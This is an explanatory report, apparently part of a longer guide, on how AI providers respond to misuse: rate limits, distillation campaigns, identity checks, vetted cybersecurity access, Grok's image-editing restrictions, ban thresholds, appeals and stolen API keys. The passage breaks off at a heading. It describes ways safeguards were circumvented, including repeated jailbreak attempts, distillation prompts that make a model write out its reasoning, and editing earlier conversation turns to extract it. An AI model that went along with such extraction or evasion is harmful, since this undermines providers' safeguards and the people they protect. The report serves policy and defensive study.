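Blocking also depends on the harm being visible in the request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to play human users on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep messaging beyond a quota. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in almost all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Anthropic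 could recognise the fraud only by looking at the whole operation, and it banned the accounts.

Sending a request to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing it. Fable 5's blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. OpenAI may block a risky cybersecurity request, slow it down or pass it to a fallback model. Telling the user about the switch matters because a developer testing a product could otherwise mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's.

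A fallback protects people only if the weaker model can't be used to do the same harm. In the dispute over Amazon's report, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so sending requests to Opus 4.8 instead would not have hindered defenders or attackers. The weaker model may also have weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Before a provider sets up an automatic fallback, it should test the weaker model on the kinds of request that the classifiers will send to it.

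### How a rate limit works

A common form of rate limit gives each account a store of permits that refills at a steady rate. Suppose an account can hold 100 permits and gains 10 a minute, and each request uses one. The user can send 100 requests at once but must then slow to 10 a minute, which allows about 14,500 in a day. When the permits run out, the system rejects or delays further requests. The provider can limit tokens as well as requests, since a cap on requests alone does little to stop someone who asks for very long answers.

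The effect of a rate limit depends on how much output the offender needs. A spammer who sends 100,000 messages to find a few victims loses most of his income if he can send only 1,000, but the same limit doesn't hinder someone who wants one recipe for a poison. Tech Policy Press (2024) suggests using rate limits against high-volume misuse, partly to give staff time to investigate. They suit this purpose because staff can lift them in seconds if they were wrong.

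A limit can also help when an attacker needs many tries to get a single answer. A jailbreak that works 5 per cent of the time may need 59 tries, as in the earlier example. If the provider pauses an account for the day after ten blocked requests, those tries take six days and leave staff a clear record of someone testing the safeguards. Counting only blocked requests spares most heavy users, but it still affects novelists and security staff whom classifiers repeatedly flag by mistake.

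O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that raises its hourly cap on prompts and finds that this makes autonomous agents practical, because under the old cap they had stopped a few minutes into each hour. Some users then use the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except customers it had already put on an approved list, such as emergency services. It takes several months to identify the offenders and lift the cap again. The list has to exist before the incident, because an ambulance service that first has to apply for an exemption may lose its software when it needs it.

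### Distillation and the limits of a cap

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. This is normal when the other model's owner agrees, but Anthropic says several Chinese AI companies have covertly distilled Claude on a very large scale. The largest such campaign it has measured involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Each request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models.

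If Anthropic had capped every account at 1,000 exchanges a day, collecting 151 million exchanges would have taken 151,000 account-days, or about 1,700 accounts working for 90 days. Alibaba's first pool alone had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that made the traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

The cap would hardly have slowed the campaign even at its peak, when more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each account averaged about 860, which is below the cap. To stop 5,000 accounts from collecting the full amount in 90 days, Anthropic would have needed a cap of about 335 exchanges per account per day. An honest developer whose coding agent sends a request at every step could exceed that in an afternoon.

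Other campaigns in the report used each account even more lightly:

| Company | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

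The averages assume that the accounts shared the traffic evenly. Moonshot was passing its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its Kimi model. At six requests a day, its accounts would have looked less active than many ordinary users' accounts, so any per-account cap low enough to affect them would also have restricted those users.

A cap is much more effective when the provider can apply it to a group of linked accounts. If Anthropic had recognised all of Alibaba's accounts as one customer and limited them to 1,000 exchanges a day in total, the campaign would have taken more than 400 years. Anthropic therefore looks for irregular activity and signs of shared proxy services, and tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them together.

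Several companies may use the same proxy service, which complicates enforcement. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Other traffic comes through API keys stolen from legitimate businesses. Limiting or banning one of those accounts may stop the thief, but it also penalises the business whose key was stolen.

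Anthropic also tries to make each exchange less useful to a copier. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full reasoning. Fable 5.1 stops new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common trick for getting a model to reveal its reasoning. The report doesn't measure how much these changes reduce distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has published only part of its evidence, so outsiders can't fully check who ran each campaign, but capping accounts one at a time has the same problem whoever was responsible.

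### Identity checks and vetted access

An identity check makes each additional account harder to obtain. Suppose a false identity that passes the check costs $50. The 1,700 accounts needed under a cap of 1,000 exchanges a day would cost $85,000, which a large technology company could afford. A cap of 100 would raise that to about 16,800 accounts and $840,000. The two controls strengthen each other because a lower cap forces an offender to buy more identities.

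Checking every user's identity would burden millions of honest users and exclude people without suitable documents. Anthropic can instead require a check when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Even when the identity is genuine, the check confirms only who opened the account. Anthropic found that more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller were using one account. One of them used Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

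With vetted access, the developer also checks what a person does and why they need the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a version for cybersecurity. The developer's filters block dual-use requests, such as requests for code that demonstrates an exploit, unless they come from authenticated researchers. The developer needs to classify requests accurately, identify researchers reliably, and keep monitoring the people it has approved.

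Anthropic's biology cases show why the text of a request may not be enough to decide whether to allow it. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins and build a system for designing new ones. The researcher said the aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the same work could have produced paralysing agents. The biology classifier let most of it through, as Anthropic had intended, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic later banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. It already runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which *After the Award* (2026) includes in a study of academic access to advanced AI.

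OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity, now called Daybreak, has two levels of approval. OpenAI describes how they change what a user gets:

| | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | – | Adults, organisations and governments | Organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
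| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. The key makes it harder to steal a trusted account, which would be more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. Approved users must also switch on the relaxed safeguards, so the usual safeguards still apply to their other work. They may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test.

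The main objection is that vetting shuts out legitimate researchers. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, however skilled they are, so they face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra even after OpenAI has approved them for Blue. Daybreak isn't available in every region. If OpenAI's verification system rejects someone, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access.

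These exclusions matter because the standard safeguards affect defenders too. When OpenAI launched the scheme, it acknowledged that its monitoring might interfere with developers and security professionals. Large organisations may also find it easier to get attention. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had just extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic was then still developing a formal programme to decide who would get Mythos 5.

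OpenAI's help pages don't give an approval rate, so it is hard to tell how many qualified people the scheme turns away. But without vetting, the provider would have to give everyone the same safeguards, and would either refuse more defenders or help more attackers. That is a good argument for having a scheme, but it doesn't justify this one's narrower rules. OpenAI could keep the security requirements and still let individuals apply for Red with references from organisations they have helped, or have a person reconsider failed checks.

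### Switching off Grok's image editing

When a harm depends on one feature, the provider can switch off that feature and leave the rest of the model available. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could give its chatbot, Grok, a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that people made and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

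Public outrage led Grok's developer, xAI, to restrict the feature in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the aim was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. A payment record makes an offender easier to trace but doesn't stop a subscriber from making the same picture. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that people could still make images without a subscription in the separate Grok app.

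On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. Within three days, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. It also stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X in places where such images are illegal. Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence in October and had reached no finding.

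The restriction worked only in part. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised pictures in such large numbers. But Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave the chatbot a series of prompts after the announcement, and it sometimes made such pictures even when they said the subject hadn't consented. This small test shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. One picture is enough to hurt the person in it, so reducing the number posted in public was not sufficient.

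X's announcement covered the Grok account and Grok within X, and part of it applied only in certain countries. A provider that wants to remove a harmful function has to restrict it everywhere the model runs, including separate apps and the API, and then test each route as an offender would. Harmless users would also be unable to do things like retouch their own beach photographs, but that loss is small compared with the harm. The provider can restore the function once it can reliably tell permitted edits from prohibited ones.

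### Limiting a deployer or withdrawing the model

When an end user of another company's product misuses the model, the provider can ask that company to remove the user or, if the company sends safety identifiers, block the user directly. If the misuse is more widespread, the provider can limit how many end users or applications the company may serve, forbid certain uses, or switch the company to a narrower model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting such measures in contracts in advance. OpenAI already lets businesses use Daybreak for their own security work but forbids them from passing the relaxed safeguards on to their customers.

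Withdrawal is reasonable when the possible harm is severe, anyone could cause it, and the provider can't stop it another way. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early examples. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Few people could have come to depend on either in that time. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies have built into their systems could itself cause serious harm, so the provider should agree with such customers beforehand on what they will use instead.

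A partial withdrawal may be possible if the provider already knows who its customers are. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality, so better identity checks might have allowed a narrower response. But even if only approved customers keep access, attackers could break into their accounts. In another imagined case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers this option and rejects it for that reason.

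### When to limit and when to ban

A simple calculation can help staff choose between doing nothing, limiting an account and banning it. Suppose that misuse costs 100 units if nobody stops it. A wrongful ban costs a harmless user 10, and a wrongful rate limit costs 1. The limit removes 60 per cent of the harm and a ban removes all of it. If p is the probability that the account is being misused, the expected costs are:

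| Action | Cost if the account is being misused | Cost if it is harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Rate limit | 40 | 1 | 40p + (1 − p) = 1 + 39p |
| Ban | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |

Doing nothing and limiting the account have the same expected loss when 100p = 1 + 39p, which gives p = 1/61, or about 1.6 per cent. Limiting and banning have the same expected loss when 1 + 39p = 10(1 − p), which gives p = 9/49, or about 18 per cent. The provider should therefore do nothing below 1.6 per cent, limit the account between 1.6 and 18 per cent, and ban it above 18 per cent.

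An 18 per cent threshold may seem low, since more than four in five accounts at that level are harmless. It follows from the assumption that misuse is ten times as costly as a wrongful ban. Different assumptions move the thresholds a long way:

| Assumption changed | Do nothing | Rate limit | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1.6% | 1.6% to 18% | Above 18% |
| Harm costs 10,000 | Below 0.017% | 0.017% to 0.22% | Above 0.22% |
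| Harm costs 10,000 and the limit removes only 5% of it | Below 0.1% | Never | Above 0.1% |
| A ban removes only 80% of the harm because the offender returns | Below 1.6% | 1.6% to 31% | Above 31% |
| A wrongful ban costs 1,000 because it cuts off a deployer's customers | Below 1.6% | 1.6% to 96% | Above 96% |

In the third row, one answer is almost enough to cause a catastrophe. A rate limit is never the best choice in this case, because it burdens a harmless user a tenth as much as a ban but prevents only a twentieth of the harm. A limit with that burden is worth using only if it prevents more than a tenth of the harm.

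That row also appears to justify banning a user when the chance that they are an offender is only one in a thousand, which would mean closing about 1,000 accounts to stop one offender, because the model includes too few choices. Suppose the provider can also block dangerous subjects on the account, which removes 99 per cent of the harm and imposes a loss of 2 units on a harmless user. Blocking is then the best option when the chance is between about 0.02 and 7.4 per cent, and a ban makes sense only above that. This helps explain why providers accept so many false positives in their biology classifiers when they couldn't justify banning the same users.

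The calculation also omits the option of investigating further. At the 18 per cent threshold, a limit and a ban each have an expected loss of about 8.2 units. A reviewer who could tell for certain whether the account was being misused would avoid nearly all of that loss, apart from any harm during the review. A provider can therefore limit the account while someone reads its record, then lift the limit or ban the account, depending on the evidence.

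The probabilities are uncertain. A provider can't treat a classifier score of 0.18 as an 18 per cent chance of misuse unless it has checked that about 18 per cent of accounts with that score in live traffic turn out to be harmful. It has to repeat the check periodically, because precision falls when misuse becomes rarer.

The losses also fall on different people. A provider that bans an honest customer loses a subscription, but a fraud victim may lose her savings at no cost to the provider. If the provider counts only its own losses, it may value the harm at 5 units instead of 100. With the other figures unchanged, it would do nothing until the chance of misuse reached 25 per cent, and would ban the account only above about 82 per cent.

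## Suspending accounts and handling appeals

When narrower controls won't stop the harm, a provider can suspend the account temporarily or ban it permanently. Either step takes effect within seconds, and a mistake can stop an innocent person's work, or a whole company's if its staff share one organisation account. A good procedure makes such mistakes rarer and quicker to correct.

### The steps of a suspension

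A provider can work through a suspension in eight steps:

1. Copy the evidence to a place where the user can't delete it.
2. Work out who is responsible: the account's owner, one employee, a deployer's end user or a thief.
3. Decide whether the evidence is strong enough for the sanction.
4. Decide whether to act at once or warn first.
5. Restrict the smallest unit that contains the misuse, such as one employee's access.
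6. Find linked accounts and close them at the same time.
7. Tell the user what has happened, why, and how to appeal.
8. Settle data and payments, and watch for the offender's return.

The amount of evidence needed for a ban depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier calculation, a ban made sense once the chance of misuse passed 18 per cent, but only above 96 per cent if it would also cut off a deployer's customers. OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations, but doesn't say how certain its staff must be. A provider could require a second reviewer for any ban that affects many people, since half an hour of extra checking is little compared with a day's lost work for 60 employees.

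A provider should suspend an account immediately when delay could cause serious harm, for instance if a user is planning an attack or a scammer is waiting for a victim to send money. Warning first makes sense when the user may not know the rule and little harm is likely in the meantime. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as an opportunity to change behaviour before OpenAI restricts the account. Users can appeal warnings as well as bans. OpenAI lists phishing among its common reasons for warnings, which seems a poor fit because phishers already know they are breaking the rules.

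Business customers usually get more notice than consumers. As of July 2025, Microsoft emailed Azure OpenAI customers when it confirmed abuse and typically let them explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse was severe or recurring.

| | ChatGPT account | OpenAI API customer | Azure OpenAI customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual first step | Warning for some violations | Error message and warning email | Email about the confirmed abuse |
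| Time to respond | Varies with the warning | Usually seven days | Typically a chance to explain or remedy |
| When access can end sooner | An offence that merits a ban | Suspicious cybersecurity traffic above a threshold | Severe or recurring abuse |

OpenAI thus treats businesses more like Microsoft does than its consumer rules suggest. Treating consumers and businesses differently is reasonable, because the person who types into ChatGPT usually controls the account, while a business may not know what one of its customers or employees has done. But it means that an individual who depends on ChatGPT for her living may get less chance to explain herself than a company would.

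### Linked accounts, data and payments

A ban achieves little if the offender opens another account, so the provider also has to look for linked accounts. The person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first. A shared payment card, telephone number or device can reveal a link, but families and colleagues share these too. A link to a banned account is therefore a good reason to review another account before deciding whether to close it.

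An identity check ties an account more firmly to a person. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users must show a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. The company Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when reviewing an appeal but doesn't keep copies. Verification also makes a wrongful ban harder to escape, because someone banned under a verified identity can't start again with a new email address.

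Identity checks can also prevent some bans. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reports that, from July 2026, Anthropic could ask for identification from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal. A passport can show that a user is an adult, but appeals about purpose need other evidence, such as a contract showing that a security researcher had the owner's permission to attack a server.

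A banned user may have months of work in the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* says people banned from its consumer plans for breaking the Usage Policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account. Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation, which makes sense if the conversations contain working malware or a victim's stolen records. Letting banned users delete their accounts also lets offenders destroy evidence, unless the provider has already copied what it needs for an appeal or a police request.

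When a provider closes an account, it should stop subscription renewals and tell the user whether it will refund unused time. Reversing a ban can also involve payments. OpenAI said a fault caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly on 5 June 2026. According to a log in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), OpenAI identified the problem within an hour of its first public notice and, less than two hours later, reported that services had recovered. But it was still finding affected users that evening and repairing their subscriptions and credits, and it closed the incident about 17 hours after the first notice.

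### When an employer loses every account

On 17 April 2026, more than 60 people at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude at the same time. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice in which Anthropic said that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of Usage Policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The notice didn't identify the rule at issue and directed the company to a web form. Pato Molina, a Belo executive, complained publicly on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Belo regained access after 15 hours.

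Molina described the ban as a false positive, but neither article quotes an explanation from Anthropic, so it isn't clear whether a classifier had made a mistake or one employee had broken the rules. If the notice was accurate, people had checked the signals before Anthropic cut off the company. In a case like this, human review helps only if the reviewer considers whether the evidence implicates the whole company. It is also unclear whether Molina's post sped up the reversal, but if it did, a company with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

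False flags add up quickly when a provider counts them across a whole organisation. Suppose 60 harmless employees have 200 conversations each, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, as in the earlier example. The organisation can expect 12 false flags, so a provider that acts after three would almost certainly act against it. Counting each employee's flags separately would reduce the chance that anyone reaches three to about 7 per cent, and would show the provider whose conversations were flagged.

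Anthropic says it bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds for violations across the entire account. If those thresholds don't account for usage volume, large customers will reach them more often than small ones with the same rate of violations. Anthropic doesn't publish how it sets the thresholds.

When the evidence concerns one employee, the provider can suspend that person's access and tell the organisation's administrator. The employer can then check whether the employee was doing authorised work, such as testing the company's own defences. Telling the administrator would be a mistake if the company itself were the offender, like the Chinese studio that used Claude to impersonate people on dating apps. If many employees, or the administrator, misuse the system in similar ways, the provider has reason to close the organisation's whole account without notice.

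The provider should also tell an organisation's administrator directly when it bans the whole organisation. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unconfirmed account by an anonymous poster, alpinisme, describes about 70 people at an agricultural technology company waking to emails that each looked like a personal ban. They learned from one another on Slack that the whole company was affected, and their administrators had received no warning. Anthropic's help page describes a milder measure, putting an organisation "on hold" after unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing can see which organisation is on hold and request a review.

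### When a deployer's end user offends

Sending the optional safety identifiers can reduce the number of a deployer's customers who lose access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may restrict the entire organisation's access for seven days over suspicious cybersecurity traffic if the deployer doesn't send them. The organisation can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access sooner. If the deployer does send identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a service that passes such identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a deployer can use the same approach with several providers.

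An end user can have less protection than the organisation deploying the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk first gets an error and an email. It loses access to the model only if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. But if OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its rules, it can block that user's identifier from all its models, and it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". These blocks currently concern risky or suspicious biology and chemistry.

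A student whom OpenAI wrongly blocks could therefore convince the deployer that the block was a mistake and still have no access. The deployer chooses the identifiers, so it could give her a new one. But a dishonest deployer could do the same for a real offender, and OpenAI asks deployers to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts. A way to unblock identifiers would let OpenAI correct its mistakes without this workaround.

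Deployers also need their own appeals procedure. The provider sees only an identifier for each user, ideally one that doesn't reveal the user's name or email address, so only the deployer can match it to a customer, ask what the customer was doing and pass the explanation on to the provider. The deployer should keep a secure record of which identifier belongs to whom, and its terms should warn customers that the model's provider may block them.

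When a provider restricts a deployer's entire service, the deployer may not know which requests caused the restriction. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block* (Alvarez, 2025), a business customer reports that Azure temporarily blocked the customer's entire service for behaviour that might violate the content policy. The customer suspected that medical students had uploaded study material with explicit terminology, and expected Azure to refuse only the offending requests. That suspicion may be wrong, but the customer could have tested it if Azure had supplied the times and category of the flagged requests.

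### When a thief uses a customer's key

An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows whose account to charge. Anyone who steals the key can use the model in the customer's name. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, thieves gain free computing power, a key they can sell, and a way to hide their own activity.

Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The attackers stole AI keys from Anthropic's customers while breaking into companies, and used one key for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. One operator also kept developing a website that sold stolen payment cards. The group didn't break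 into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the attackers and worked with the authorities, other companies and victims to deal with the damage.

An automated system that looked only at the key could have blamed the customer for the thief's requests. The provider should cancel the key, contact the customer immediately, and keep the account open if its other traffic looks normal. It should also give the customer the times and network addresses of the suspicious requests, which may help them discover how the thief got in.

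A thief is harder to tell from a dishonest customer when he spreads his requests across many customers' accounts. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. He built software that searched public files for exposed keys, tested them and divided his requests among them, so each customer's account showed only part of his activity. A sudden change in subject, hours or location can reveal a stolen key. If an online shop has used Claude only to answer questions about deliveries, and someone begins using its key to scan a political party's servers at night, the key was more likely stolen than put to a new use by the shop.

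The owner needs to close the original leak before creating a new key. Anthropic found criminals offering cheap access to AI models through software that actually stole users' credentials. When victims reset their accounts, the software also sent the criminals the new session tokens (codes that keep a user signed in). Cancelling a key on such a computer would interrupt the misuse only until the owner signed in again.

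OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account that appears compromised, to protect its owner. On its appeal form, it asks for the possible time of the compromise and details of any unauthorised charges. Offenders can falsely claim that their accounts were stolen, so reviewers should compare the disputed requests with the owner's earlier traffic and sign-in records. The provider also has to decide who pays for the thief's requests, because if it charges the owner for three weeks of attacks, it makes money from misuse that it failed to notice.

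### How often Anthropic bans people and reverses the decision

In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals in the same period and reversed 1,700 bans. Two earlier reports, Anthropic (2025) from February and Anthropic (2025) from August, give figures for two earlier half-years. In July, Anthropic (2026) added figures for the latest period, which are much larger.

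| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals upheld | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

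The percentages are calculated as if each period's appeals and reversals concerned that period's bans, though someone banned in December may appeal in January. Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why reversals rose so much faster. It may have made more mistakes, become better at recognising them, or reversed many bans that came from one faulty rule.

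Even in the latest figures, the 0.37 per cent reversal rate may not be the share of bans that were wrong. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by cause. Since January 2026 its description of them has included violations of its terms and of its rules on supported countries, whereas the two 2025 pages mention only the Usage Policy. Software will have opened some of the banned accounts in bulk, and nobody is likely to appeal those bans. If they made up 10 million of the 11.4 million, the 42,000 reversals would be 3 per cent of the 1.4 million bans of real people.

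Many people who lose an account wrongly will also never appeal. They may miss the email, expect no answer or switch to another company's model. Others will appeal and lose. The number of wrongful bans depends heavily on both rates:

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Those appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans needed to produce 42,000 reversals | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | about 93,000 | 0.8% |
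| 20% | 80% | about 263,000 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 15% |

The rates in the table are invented, and the published data aren't enough to tell which row is closest to the truth. The calculation also assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake. Some may have given offenders their accounts back, as OpenAI allegedly did when it returned the account of Jane Doe's stalker a day after rejecting his appeal. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having people who weren't involved in the original decisions re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

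The volume makes careful review of every case unlikely. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans come to about 63,000 a day, and spending five minutes on each would take more than 650 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 2,200 daily appeals would take about 46 such shifts a day. Low human involvement in bans isn't necessarily careless, because staff can close thousands of identical automated accounts with a single decision. But a provider can have a person read every appeal even if it can't do the same for every ban.

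### The dispute over reasons and human review

Banned users complain most often that they don't know what they did and can't reach a person. No AI Lockout, a campaign by people who have lost accounts, wants appeals to bring "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". Its supporters' stories show what is missing from the notices, and Belo's experience fits the same pattern. Because the stories come from people with a grievance, they can't show how common bad decisions are.

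Users can find it hard to tell whether a person has looked at their case, as one exchange about OpenAI shows. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) writes that his account was caught in the wrongful suspensions of June, that an automatic reply rejected his appeal and that no human had looked at it. An OpenAI employee replied that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. Outsiders can't verify either version. OpenAI also told Madbaron that its support staff could not reopen an appeal after a final decision, and left his refund question to another team.

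Making appeal decisions final saves a provider time when a banned spammer appeals repeatedly. But the provider should make an exception when it discovers that a detector was faulty, and recheck every ban based on that detector, whether or not the user has appealed. According to Madbaron, OpenAI restored the accounts of people who had waited but not of those who had already appealed and lost. If that is right, its rule penalised people for appealing promptly.

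OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users with details and reasons. The main argument for saying little is that offenders can learn from detailed reasons what to avoid. If a provider tells a fraudster that it linked his accounts through a particular payment card, he will use different cards next time. OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards private for a similar reason.

This argument justifies hiding how a detector works, but it's a much weaker reason to hide which rule the user broke. A swindler learns little from being told he was banned for "fraud", because he knows what he was doing. The category is more useful to a novelist banned for "planning violence", who can point to her manuscript, and it would have let Belo search for the employee or product responsible. It also has some value to an offender with several schemes, because it shows which one the provider noticed, but he could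 often work that out from which of his accounts are still active.

A suspension notice could give the rule applied, the approximate dates, whether the problem lay in the user's requests, location or account security, and whether a person had reviewed the decision. It could leave out classifier scores, the exact messages that triggered the flags and the signals that linked accounts. The provider would need to say less if revealing even the type of problem could endanger someone who reported the user or alert a suspect during a police investigation. Whatever the notice leaves out, the appeal reviewer should see all the evidence and shouldn't be the person who made the first decision.

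### What the EU Digital Services Act requires

EU law already settles part of this dispute for some services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets different rules for how different kinds of online service handle content. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store material that users provide. If a hosting service suspends or closes an account because the user's material was illegal or broke the service's terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule it rests on, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge it. The requirement doesn't apply to deceptive commercial material in high volumes.

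Article 20 adds duties for online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' material to the public. They must offer a free electronic complaints system for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and a platform can't decide complaints by automation alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Small companies are largely exempt from the platform duties.

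A notice like Belo's would probably fall short of Article 17, because it said the company had violated the Usage Policy but did not explain how. Deciding which AI features the article covers is difficult. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer users' queries, including by searching the web.

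Under the designation, OpenAI must comply by January 2027 with duties such as annual risk assessments and data access for approved researchers (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). The designation doesn't by itself give banned users a right to reasons or a complaints system, because Articles 17 and 20, which grant those rights, apply to hosting services and platforms. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function in the EU are only part of its audience there. It is unclear whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately.

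Some features are easier to classify, such as the GPT Store, where users publish their own versions of ChatGPT. The store spreads users' material to the public much as a conventional platform does, and OpenAI described tools for flagging items there in its 2024 report under the DSA. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the law, but its overview does not identify them.

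A user in the EU who loses her account over a chatbot she published in the GPT Store therefore has a strong claim to a specific reason for the ban and a human decision on her complaint. Her claim is less certain if she was banned for private prompts, because it is debatable whether a chat service that keeps a user's conversations counts as a hosting service. One ban can remove both her private chats and her published work, so a provider that can't separate the two would be safer giving every banned user in the EU the reasons that Article 17 requires.

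## Deciding when to tell police, victims and other companies

A ban stops a person from using a model but doesn't change what they intend to do. The provider also can no longer see what they're doing, unless they come back under another account. So when staff ban someone who seems dangerous, they have to decide whether to tell anyone else, such as the police, the person at risk, the owner of a computer system under attack, or another company whose service the user may try next.

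### The Tumbler Ridge account

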